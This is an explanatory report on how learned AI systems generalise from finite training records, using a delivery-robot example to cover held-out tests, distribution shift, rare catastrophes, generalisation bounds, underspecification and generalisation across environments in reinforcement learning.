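# How learned AI systems generalise from a limited record of past episodes, under distribution shift and rare failures

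## Episodes, records and policies: the basic terms

In machine learning, generalisation is how a learned system behaves on cases outside its training data. Such a system derives its rule from a finite set of past cases, whereas a programmer writes the rules of a conventional program. In use, the learned system meets cases that match none of the past ones exactly. Its rule often still works, but it can fail when the new cases differ in kind from the old ones, or when a case is so rare that the training data held no example of it. Both problems matter more as people use learned systems for tasks where one mistake can do lasting harm, such as driving a car or operating on a patient.

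Researchers in statistics, reinforcement learning and AI safety have all written about these problems, often using different words for much the same things. One invented example is enough to define the terms.

### A delivery robot

A wheeled robot carries parcels from the mail room of an office building to desks on the floors above. Its engineers have recordings of 10,000 trips. Each recording begins when someone loads a parcel and ends when the parcel reaches its desk or the trip fails, for example because the robot gets stuck or runs out of time. Twice a second, the robot receives a camera image and its position, then sets its speed and steering. A five-minute trip therefore has T = 600 time steps.

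An *episode* is one complete trip, from loading to outcome. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The *record* is the finite set of past episodes on which engineers trained or tested a system, and n is the number of episodes in it. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Here it is a neural network that takes image and position as inputs and outputs speed and steering.

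A *loss* is a number that measures how badly an episode went. The simplest loss for the robot is 0 if the parcel arrived and 1 if it did not; a finer one is the number of minutes the parcel was delayed. Reinforcement learning usually works with rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed.

*Training* is the search for a policy with a low average loss on the record. For a neural network, it consists of many small adjustments to numerical weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss used in training can differ from the one engineers use to judge the result. For example, if a person steered the robot by remote control on the recorded trips, training can penalise each departure from that person's steering, while the engineers care about what happens to the parcels. Many policies would fit the same 10,000 trips, and which one training produces depends on the learner's *inductive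 bias*, which is whatever makes it favour one policy over others that fit equally well. *Deployment* is the use of the finished policy on real parcels, for N trips that are not in the record.

Dividing the robot's working life into trips is a modelling choice. The textbook chapter distinguishes episodic tasks from continuing ones, and one of its examples of a continuing task is a robot with a long life span. Episodes assume a reset, meaning that each one starts afresh however the last one ended. This is roughly true for the delivery robot, which returns to the mail room and takes the next parcel. It is less true when a wheel is bent or a fallen parcel blocks a corridor for the rest of the afternoon, because these problems carry over into later trips.

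### The same structure in other systems

An image classifier has the shortest possible episodes (T = 1), with one image in and one label out. Paul Christiano's post *learning with catastrophes* (May 2016) treats this kind of learning as the special case in which an episode's transcript is a single input and its label. A standard dataset for image classifiers is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the accuracy of current methods on it at about 99.87%. With a loss of 1 for each wrong digit, that is an average loss of 0.0013, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images.

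For a program that plays chess, an episode is one game, the policy maps a board position to a move, and T is the number of moves. Sutton and Barto's chapter proposes a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. It warns against adding rewards for captured pieces, because the program might then find ways to capture pieces even if it loses the game.

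Episodes for language models vary widely in length. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the older practice of training a model on human preferences as a one-step problem, in which the episode starts with a single prompt and ends after a single response. When the model works as an agent, it acts over many steps, sees only part of the world's state, and produces both text for a reader and commands that call a tool or change something. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on training such agents, defines an episode as one task drawn from a distribution of tasks, followed by T turns in which the model issues a command and the environment executes it. A request to repair a piece of software is therefore one episode, however many turns the repair takes. The model often receives a score only at the end of the episode.

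Episode length matters when someone counts evidence. If every trip lasts five minutes, the robot's record contains about six million time steps but only 10,000 outcomes.

### What a held-out test measures

The average loss on the training trips is a poor forecast of the loss on later ones. A policy that stored the 10,000 trips and replayed them would score perfectly on the record and be useless on the next parcel. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the trained model depends on the training data, so its error on that data is generally a biased estimate of its error on the wider population. With fresh data, the model is fixed beforehand, so estimating its error only requires estimating a mean.

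A *held-out test* therefore uses episodes that played no part in training. Suppose the engineers let the trained policy drive the robot on 1,000 further delivery jobs of the same kind as those in the record, and it delivers 970 parcels. The average test loss, the sum of the 1,000 losses divided by 1,000, is 0.03.

Applying the figure of 0.03 to future trips requires assuming that episodes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This is like drawing from an urn that holds every delivery job the building could generate, each in proportion to how often it occurs. Every episode in training, testing and deployment is an *independent draw* from that urn, meaning that no draw affects another. The urn represents a fixed distribution that nobody ever sees. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) similarly asks researchers to think of the questions in a language-model test as a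 random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions.

Under this assumption, the average loss over test episodes approaches the expected loss, which is the average over the whole urn, as the test grows. When each episode either succeeds or fails, Miller measures the likely error with the usual formula for the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the success rate over n episodes. For s = 0.97 and n = 1,000, this is about half a percentage point, so a 95% confidence interval for the robot's true delivery rate runs from roughly 96% to 98%.

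Suppose that a red carpet leads to the lifts on every floor the robot has visited. If the test floors come from the same distribution, a policy that steers by the carpet will do as well as one that steers by the lift doors. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) states that when test data come from the same distribution as the training data, every correlation that held in training will also hold in the test. The score is therefore a fair estimate of performance on further draws from that distribution, but it gives no information about performance in a building with different carpets.

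Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify inferring expected loss from a test score. The test data must be independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. Weaker versions can suffice, they add, but often require a larger sample. Ordinary practice can break these conditions. If the engineers study the thirty failed trips, adjust the policy and run the same 1,000 jobs again, the test data are no longer independent of the policy. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same problem in machine-learning contests, where competitors' public scores keep rising but their true performance does not.

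Dependence between episodes is harder to notice. Suppose the 1,000 test trips took place over 40 days, 25 a day, and trips on the same day resembled one another because the same corridor was blocked or the same lift was out of order. The average would still be a reasonable estimate, but its error bar would be too narrow. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a factor of 3.4 for groups of related test prompts with m = 25 and ρ = 0.1. With the same values, the robot's 1,000 trips would provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, would grow by a factor of about 1.8, widening the interval to about 95% to 99%. Miller found a larger effect in real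 data. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

### Three separate questions

Someone who reads that the robot delivers 97% of its parcels may want to know any of three things, and the figure is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

One question is whether the robot's average will stay good next month, when it will serve the same tenants at the same hours by the same routes. The held-out test measures this, and the result is about 97%, within the error bar.

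Another question is whether the average will stay good when the mix of situations changes. Suppose 900 of the test trips took place by day, with 891 deliveries, and 100 in the evening, when cleaners' trolleys stand in the corridors, with 79 deliveries. The building's manager then moves half of all deliveries to the evening. If the success rates stay at 99% by day and 79% in the evening, the overall rate falls from 97% to 89%, although neither the policy nor any corridor has changed. The engineers can calculate this fall only because the record includes evening trips. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the process that produced the record and the process that produces the situations met in use.

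The last is whether any single trip ends in disaster. Suppose that one evening the stairwell door, always shut before, is open, and someone is carrying a box up the stairs. With a loss of 1 for each failed trip, thirty undelivered parcels give the same score as twenty-nine undelivered parcels and one person knocked down the stairs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training has a similar problem, because developers typically train systems to perform well on average, which can leave the probability of rare and very harmful events more or less uncontrolled.

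Good performance on one measure does not guarantee good performance on the others. For example, a robot that avoids stairwells may never hurt anyone but still leave half the parcels in the mail room.

### Why a catastrophe is not just a large loss

Giving a fall a larger loss than an undelivered parcel does not always make the average loss favour the policy that avoids falls. Suppose an undelivered parcel counts as a loss of 1 and a person's fall as a loss of 1,000. Policy A misses 2% of parcels and never causes a fall, so its average loss is 0.02. Policy B misses 0.5% of parcels and causes a fall once in 100,000 trips. Its average loss is lower, at 0.015, made up of 0.005 for the parcels and 0.01 for the falls. Over 100,000 trips, B delivers 1,500 more parcels than A and causes, on average, one person to fall down the stairs.

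Someone who finds this unacceptable can raise the penalty for a fall, but enough parcels will outweigh any finite penalty. An infinite penalty makes every policy with any chance of a fall equally bad, which doesn't help in choosing between real machines. In practice, a record of 10,000 trips with policy B would also have about a 90% chance of containing no falls, and the total penalty calculated from it would then be zero, however large the penalty for each fall.

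In this report, a *catastrophe* is a failure that cannot be undone or made good by later success. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, similarly use the word for any irreparable harm, including small-scale harm such as a serious medical error. Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. These two definitions mostly cover the same events, but this report defines the term by whether the damage can be repaired because that matters most for learning.

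Sutton and Barto's chapter contains a contrasting example, in which a robot can recover from failure. The robot collects empty cans and gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. It then goes back to work with a full battery, so three more cans make up for the penalty. The delivery robot cannot recover like this once it goes down the stairwell. Whether an event counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on where it happens. In a simulator, engineers can restart the program, so the robot can go down the stairs a thousand times in training without doing any damage.

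Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all learning theory assumes, openly or tacitly, that no single mistake is too harmful, typically because actions have no permanent effects or because the system restarts in this way with each episode. Under that assumption, a learner can make any number of mistakes as long as its mistake rate falls towards zero. A robot that misses 100 parcels in its first 10,000 trips and 1,000 in its first million has cut its failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, which is a success for parcels. It would not be a success if each failure were a death, because the total would still have risen from 100 to 1,000.

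Plaut and colleagues assign each time step a probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and aim to maximise the product of these probabilities instead of their sum. If a trip has 599 perfectly safe steps and one that makes disaster certain, the sum is 599 out of a possible 600, but the product is 0. They therefore require the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero, whereas the usual theory requires this only of the average loss per step.

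Christiano proposes describing a system by two numbers, its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs. Engineers may still accept a very small probability of catastrophe, but they do so explicitly, without letting 1,500 delivered parcels offset a fall in a single average. That probability is hard to find because, as Plaut and colleagues note, people observe only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. Unless someone logs near misses, a trip on which the robot passed a centimetre from the open stairwell is recorded as a delivered parcel, just like a trip that never went near the stairs.

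## Why the record alone does not settle new cases

The delivery robot has carried 10,000 parcels past people, trolleys, bins and doors, but never past a vase. One morning a tenant puts a tall glass vase on the floor by the lifts, in the middle of the robot's usual path. Nothing in the 10,000 trips determines whether the robot will drive round it. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

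1. Many policies fit the record equally well.
2. Some of these policies act differently in situations outside the record.
3. The record gives no reason to prefer one of them to another, because they all have the same loss on it.
4. Therefore something other than the record settles what the robot does in those situations.

A simple count shows that many policies fit the record. Suppose the robot faces one situation on each trip and either stops or drives on. Suppose also that 20 yes-or-no facts describe each situation completely (is something ahead, is it moving, is it taller than the robot, and so on). There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible situations. Even if every recorded trip had a different one, more than a million would be missing from the record. A policy could stop or drive on in each of these without changing its loss on the record, so at least 2^1,000,000 policies fit perfectly.

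The robot's data are compatible with both a policy that would spare the vase and one that would break it. The first steers round anything in its path. The second steers round only the kinds of object in the record, which don't include vases, and drives straight at everything else. Both policies deliver every recorded parcel.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. "Steer round anything" is probably the simpler policy, and someone might argue that the data therefore support it. But the preference for simple policies comes from the engineers or their training method, not from the robot's camera data. More test trips in the same vase-free building would not help either, because both policies would pass. A better reply is to enlarge the record, for example by starting from a network that has already learned from millions of photographs, including some of vases. The robot may well avoid the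 vase then, but the same argument applies to whatever the photographs leave out.

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere. Many curves pass through the same few points, and each new point can rule out some of them but never add any. Lei and Cooper then kept the data the same and changed only the wording of the prompt. Naming the correct family of curves improved the predictions, and naming a wrong family made them worse.

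### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert published a theorem that extends this counting argument to learning algorithms. It assumes a finite set of situations, each with one right answer out of c possible answers, and treats every assignment of right answers to situations as equally likely. Under these assumptions, whatever the record contains, every learning algorithm has the same expected error rate on situations outside it: 1 − 1/c, or one half when there are two possible answers.

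When the only possible answers are "stop" and "drive on", each is right for any given situation outside the record in exactly half of the assignments that agree with the record. Any answer is therefore wrong in half of them. Averaged over all these assignments, an algorithm trained on 10,000 trips does no better on new situations than a coin toss.

The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, and the usual reply is that real problems do not arise this way. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. Nearly all long sequences have no description much shorter than themselves, so a problem drawn uniformly would almost always have no pattern. For example, ramming a trolley might be right on one floor of a building and wrong on the next for no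 reason. The paper argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks' biases suit that structure.

This is a good reason to expect learning to work in general. However, it relies partly on an assumption about the world, so the record alone still does not settle new cases, as the vase argument concluded. It also does not guarantee that the assumption holds for any particular object in the robot's path.

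### What a clean record can guarantee

With a restricted set of policies and independent trips from one distribution, a record does support a guarantee about the average. Let H be a finite class of policies that the engineers fixed before seeing the record, and let |H| be their number. Suppose training finds a policy in H with no failures on n trips. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its failure rate on further trips from the same distribution is at most

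(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A policy that fails on more than a fraction ε of all trips has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^n of completing n independent trips without a failure, and this is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such policies, so the chance that at least one of them completes all n trips without a failure is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

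Suppose 100 bits are enough to specify any policy in the class, so that |H| = 2^100, or about 10^30, and ln|H| is about 69.3. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) adds 3.0. Dividing the total, 72.3, by 10,000 clean trips gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. The bound is low even for such a large class because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies.

A bound of 0.7% is useful for parcels but not for a disaster that must not happen more than once in a million trips, because 0.7% is about 7,000 in a million. Reaching one in a million by this formula would take 72 million clean trips. The bound also no longer holds after a distribution shift, since the term (1 − ε)^n applies only to trips from the original distribution. In the building without vases, both of the robot's candidate policies may have a failure rate of zero, in which case both satisfy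 the bound.

Neural networks need a refinement. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to specify, and with 10,000 trips the formula would then bound the failure rate at over 2,000. Any bound of 1 or more is *vacuous*, because no failure rate can exceed 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a bound that replaces the size of the class with a weight P(h), which the researcher assigns to each policy h before seeing the data. It also allows for failures on the record:

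expected loss ≤ loss on the record + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where Δ is the range of the loss. For a policy with weight 2^−100 and the robot's other figures, the added term is about 6 percentage points.

If shorter descriptions are weighted more heavily, a network that compresses to a small file gets a strong guarantee, however many parameters it has. Researchers can calculate the guarantee by training the network, measuring its loss on the training data, compressing the network and putting the loss and file size into the formula. Wilson cites a guarantee that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

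### Bounds for language models

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much worse this prediction can be on fresh tokens than on the training text. Loss is measured in nats, a unit of information, and guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats per token. In the paper's worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats and the bound adds about 1.8. Earlier bounds, which treated whole documents as the independent units, required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance. The newer guarantee covers only the next token in contexts from the training data, so it does not directly cover the quality of longer passages the model writes.

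A bound on a model's loss can also be non-vacuous, meaning lower than the loss from random guessing, and still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using 200,000 calibration samples. Random guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits, and the measured loss was 7.37. With 32,000 samples, the bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous.

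Tighter results exist for whole tasks. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, where software can check each answer. They trained a "teacher" model without tight limits on its size, then transferred its skill to a student that differed from the original model only by a small set of coarsely rounded numbers. The accuracy guaranteed by their bounds was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's by 9–51%. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Each domain had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training examples. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail under a shift unless labelled data from the new domain are available.

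*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that bounds of this kind apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original. One such bound for Llama 2 covers a version compressed to 2 bits per weight. The objection matters less for Zhu and colleagues' student model if that is the model people use.

### Where a neural network's preferences come from

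Some of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a filter that responds to a trolley on the left also responds to one on the right. Wilson calls this a restriction bias, because the architecture rules out the alternatives. He argues that a *soft* bias, which prefers some solutions without excluding any, usually works better. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. The penalty favours a line when the data lie on one, but the higher terms are still available if the data follow a complicated curve.

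Large networks seem to have a similar preference for simple functions. Wilson cites evidence that models with more parameters can take less memory to store after training than models with fewer. One explanation is that simple solutions tolerate small changes to many weights, so they fill a larger share of the space of possible weights as the network grows. Wilson acknowledges that why this preference strengthens with size is an open question.

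The role of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is more contentious. Many researchers believe that the randomness in its steps steers training towards solutions that generalise. Wilson cites experiments in which a version without the randomness did nearly as well. In other experiments he cites, researchers drew weights at random until a set fit the data, and the results were also competitive. He concludes that the optimiser can help but is not essential.

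Pretraining on a large general dataset is another source of bias. A network trained on photographs or text applies the regularities it learned from them to a new task. The prompts in Lei and Cooper's experiments could work only because the models had already learned, at least roughly, what kind of curve "quadratic" refers to.

Wilson argues more broadly that deep learning's generalisation fits theory that has existed for decades. The opposing view draws heavily on work by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that networks able to fit random labels perfectly still generalise well when the labels are real. Traditional measures of complexity depend on what a class of models *could* fit, so they give no useful guarantee for such networks. Zhang and colleagues concluded, and repeated in 2021, that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalisation. Wilson replies that his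 polynomial behaves the same way, and that bounds based on compressed size do distinguish a network trained on real labels from one trained on noise.

There is a strong case that the behaviour is consistent with older theory. Explaining it is harder, because a bound calculated after training shows that the network is simple but not why training found a simple one. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the training curve in their own work is evidence of low complexity but does not explain it.

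### Shortcuts and underspecification

A preference for simple functions leads to errors when the simplest rule that fits the record is wrong. Steering by the red carpet, for example, may be easier to learn than recognising lift doors. In *shortcut learning*, a system relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the record but not in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, so using them improved accuracy on held-out images, but they would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

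In that case, using the shortcut improves a model's performance on the record. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in cases where performance on the record doesn't favour one model over another. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and they showed that such models can behave very differently in other settings.

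D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. In the standard model they used, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 1.5% with the second.

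"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes a test of 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones. The paper also reports similar effects in eye-disease classifiers tested on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, and in language models, where the seed affected how strongly a model linked occupations with gender.

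Neither the held-out test nor a compression bound could have identified the better copies, because both apply only to the original distribution. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application requires, which for the robot would mean putting a vase in a test corridor. They also suggest that building in the right preference need not reduce held-out accuracy, because some of the equally accurate models may already have it.

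### When varied data produce a rule

Engineers can also change the record so that shortcuts stop working. Li and Webb (2026) studied this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on a simple puzzle. The network sees three tokens that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and must complete the same pattern. For example, "m t" should continue with "t" after "k p p", but with "m" after "k p k".

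To test whether a network had learned the rule itself, Li and Webb replaced the average signal for one pattern with the average signal for the other in the network's internal activity at the third token. They measured the *flip rate*, how often the answer changed to the one the other pattern required. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the flip rate was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two, with the vocabulary still at 100, raised it to 95%.

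In another experiment, Li and Webb built a shortcut into the data. At the extreme setting, half the tokens appeared only in the A role and half only in the B role, so the third token alone was enough to identify the pattern. Networks scored nearly perfectly on held-out puzzles with or without the shortcut, but the flip rate fell from 98% without it to almost zero at this setting. When the two groups of tokens were then swapped, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with a larger vocabulary still solved the puzzles. A bias towards simpler solutions would explain the difference, since memorising the roles of thousands of tokens takes more information than learning one rule.

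Architecture mattered much less. A plain network without attention, the component that lets a transformer relate tokens to one another, also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy. Networks with small vocabularies also learned the rule eventually, if training continued long after they had mastered the task. These were small networks on an artificial puzzle, and Li and Webb leave open how the same process works in large models with mixed training data. For the robot, the equivalent of a larger vocabulary would be trips through many buildings, where carpets of every colour lead to many different places.

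## Few training environments: generalisation in reinforcement learning

All 10,000 of the delivery robot's recorded trips took place in one building. They provide plenty of evidence about future trips there, but they are a sample of only one building. In reinforcement learning, a policy's *environment* is the world it acts in, including the layout, the effects of each action and whatever earns a reward. A policy that does well on new episodes in a familiar environment can still do badly in a new one.

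Acting over many steps is also harder than classifying once. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change which photograph it gets next, but a robot that turns into the wrong corridor changes what it will observe next, and may reach places that no recorded trip visited. Small error rates also add up. If the robot has an independent 99.9% chance of acting correctly at each of 600 steps, and any error ruins the trip, it will complete only about 55% of its trips. A long episode does give a policy time to detect a mistake and try something else, but standard training often doesn't teach it to.

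### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured generalisation to new environments with CoinRun, a platform game they designed for the purpose. A character starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. The episode ends if the character hits an obstacle or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can choose exactly how many an agent trains on.

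Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They compared a small three-layer network with a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
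|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 training levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of the new ones. All the levels came from one generator, so distribution shift can't explain the gap. A lack of practice can't explain it either. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, and in that time the agent with unlimited levels played about two million different ones. An agent that played as many episodes on 100 levels would have played each level about 20,000 times.

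The same distinction applies to the previous section's bound for clean records. When the bound is applied to success in new environments, n is the number of independently drawn environments, regardless of how many episodes took place in each. The robot's record comes from one environment, so n is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated mazes, showing them only the cells around them. The agents solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes, 87% after 16,000, and more than 99% only after 128,000. When agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, several ways of discouraging memorisation, such as covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles, raised their test scores. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped most.

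However, training in exactly the test conditions is not always best. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) studied 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In several, agents trained without random disturbances outperformed agents trained with them when both were tested in the disturbed game. This tended to happen when both groups had explored similar situations and actions during training.

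### Why a visible task becomes partly hidden

Cobbe and colleagues' results do not show what an agent should do with only a few training levels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) gave a theoretical answer in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works in 95% of zoos, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are.

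The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours using the map, which succeeds 100% of the time, over peeking, which succeeds 95% of the time. If the robot then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek. More training in the same zoos would not help, because peeking is the worse strategy in every one of them.

The map of a new zoo shows where the otters are. But the robot has trained on a limited number of maps, which are consistent with several ways of reading a new one. It cannot tell which way is right, so in practice the otters' location is hidden from it.

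Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with two standard models. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees everything relevant to its next action, while in a partially observed one (POMDP), some of this is hidden. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment M, and update it on the training data D to get a posterior over the environments that are still possible. In the *epistemic POMDP*, each episode takes place in one environment drawn at random from this posterior, and the agent does not see which one it is.

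If the true environment comes from the prior, then for any policy π,

return in the epistemic POMDP = E[J_M(π) | D],

where J_M(π) is the policy's expected total reward in environment M, and the right-hand side is its expected return at test time. The proof is short, because both sides average the same rewards over the same posterior. It follows that the best policy in the epistemic POMDP has the highest expected test return of any policy. The result depends on having the right prior, which engineers rarely know.

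### Repeating a wrong guess

An ordinary classifier gets one guess, so its best choice is the most likely label, even when it is very uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues changed only the number of guesses. Their agent sees a small picture of a clothing item, chooses one of ten labels, and loses a point for each wrong guess. The episode continues until the agent guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses.

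An agent trained on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to give one fixed label for each image. When it misclassified a new image, it repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two other agents performed equally well in training but did better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried labels from most to least likely, ruling out each wrong one.

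Suppose the training data leave an 80% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 20% chance that it shows a coat. A policy that always guesses "shirt" loses 20 points if the picture shows a coat, or 4 points on average. Trying "shirt" and then "coat" loses only 0.2 points on average. A policy without memory cannot rule out labels it has already tried, but it can vary its guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Since √0.8 is twice √0.2, it should guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time, which loses about 0.8 points on average.

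Being right in most of the possible environments is not enough either. Suppose a short cut saves the delivery robot one minute in 99% of the buildings compatible with its record, but adds 200 minutes in the rest. Always taking the short cut makes the average trip about a minute longer. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy like this can do worse than acting at random.

In another of their examples, one action earns 1 point in environment A and loses 2 in environment B, a second action loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B, and waiting earns nothing. If A and B are equally likely, each active choice loses half a point on average. A policy without memory should therefore wait, although waiting is not the best choice in either environment. A policy with memory could try one action and learn from the result which environment it is in, but only if one wrong choice is tolerable.

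### An ensemble that keeps its options open

Calculating a posterior over environments is impractical when an agent sees only images. Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Such networks tend to agree where the training data settle the answer, but random differences in training can lead them to different answers where the data leave it open. Their disagreement is therefore a rough measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, the kind that more data would reduce. It can miss errors that all the networks share. If every network has learned to steer by the red carpet, they will agree even in a building where the carpet leads to a stairwell.

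Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), gives each policy a different random sample of the training levels. Each policy π_i then minimises

its usual loss + α × D(π_i ‖ π),

where π is a combined policy, D measures how far the action probabilities of π_i are from those of π, and α sets the weight of this penalty. For each action, π takes the highest probability that any member of the ensemble gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and another has 0.2 and 0.8, the maxima are 0.9 and 0.8. The combined policy then goes left 53% of the time and right 47%, so it keeps trying both directions where its members disagree.

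Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They chose four games in which earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores, and used 200 training levels per game. On new levels, LEEP clearly outperformed PPO, a standard algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell below that of its untrained starting policy, but LEEP's did not. An ensemble without the penalty also improved on PPO in Maze and Heist, but by less than LEEP. Ghosh and colleagues describe four policies as only a crude approximation to the full posterior.

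### Catastrophes in unfamiliar worlds

An agent with a higher average score may still have some disastrous episodes. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, therefore counted catastrophes separately from other failures. Their first worlds were 5×5 grids, each with one goal cell and one lava cell. An agent received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava and 0 for doing neither within 50 steps. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe. In one version the agent saw the whole grid, and in a harder one it uncovered the grid as it moved.

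The agents could enter the lava as often as necessary during training, and the test worlds also contained lava, but in different places. DQN agents still entered the lava in some unseen worlds after training on 1,000 worlds.

Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was an ensemble, which averaged nine networks' estimates of how much reward each action would bring. In one example, an agent using a single network would have moved left into the lava, but a safe move had the highest average estimate. The second was a *blocking classifier*, a separate network trained to recognise actions that led straight into lava. If it predicted a catastrophe, the agent tried its next-best action, and if no action passed, the episode ended.

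Both remedies substantially reduced catastrophes. However, with more than 100 training worlds, agents with the blocker reached the goal less often than plain DQN agents. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker also stopped some safe actions. They consider this acceptable where a catastrophe is much worse than an unfinished task.

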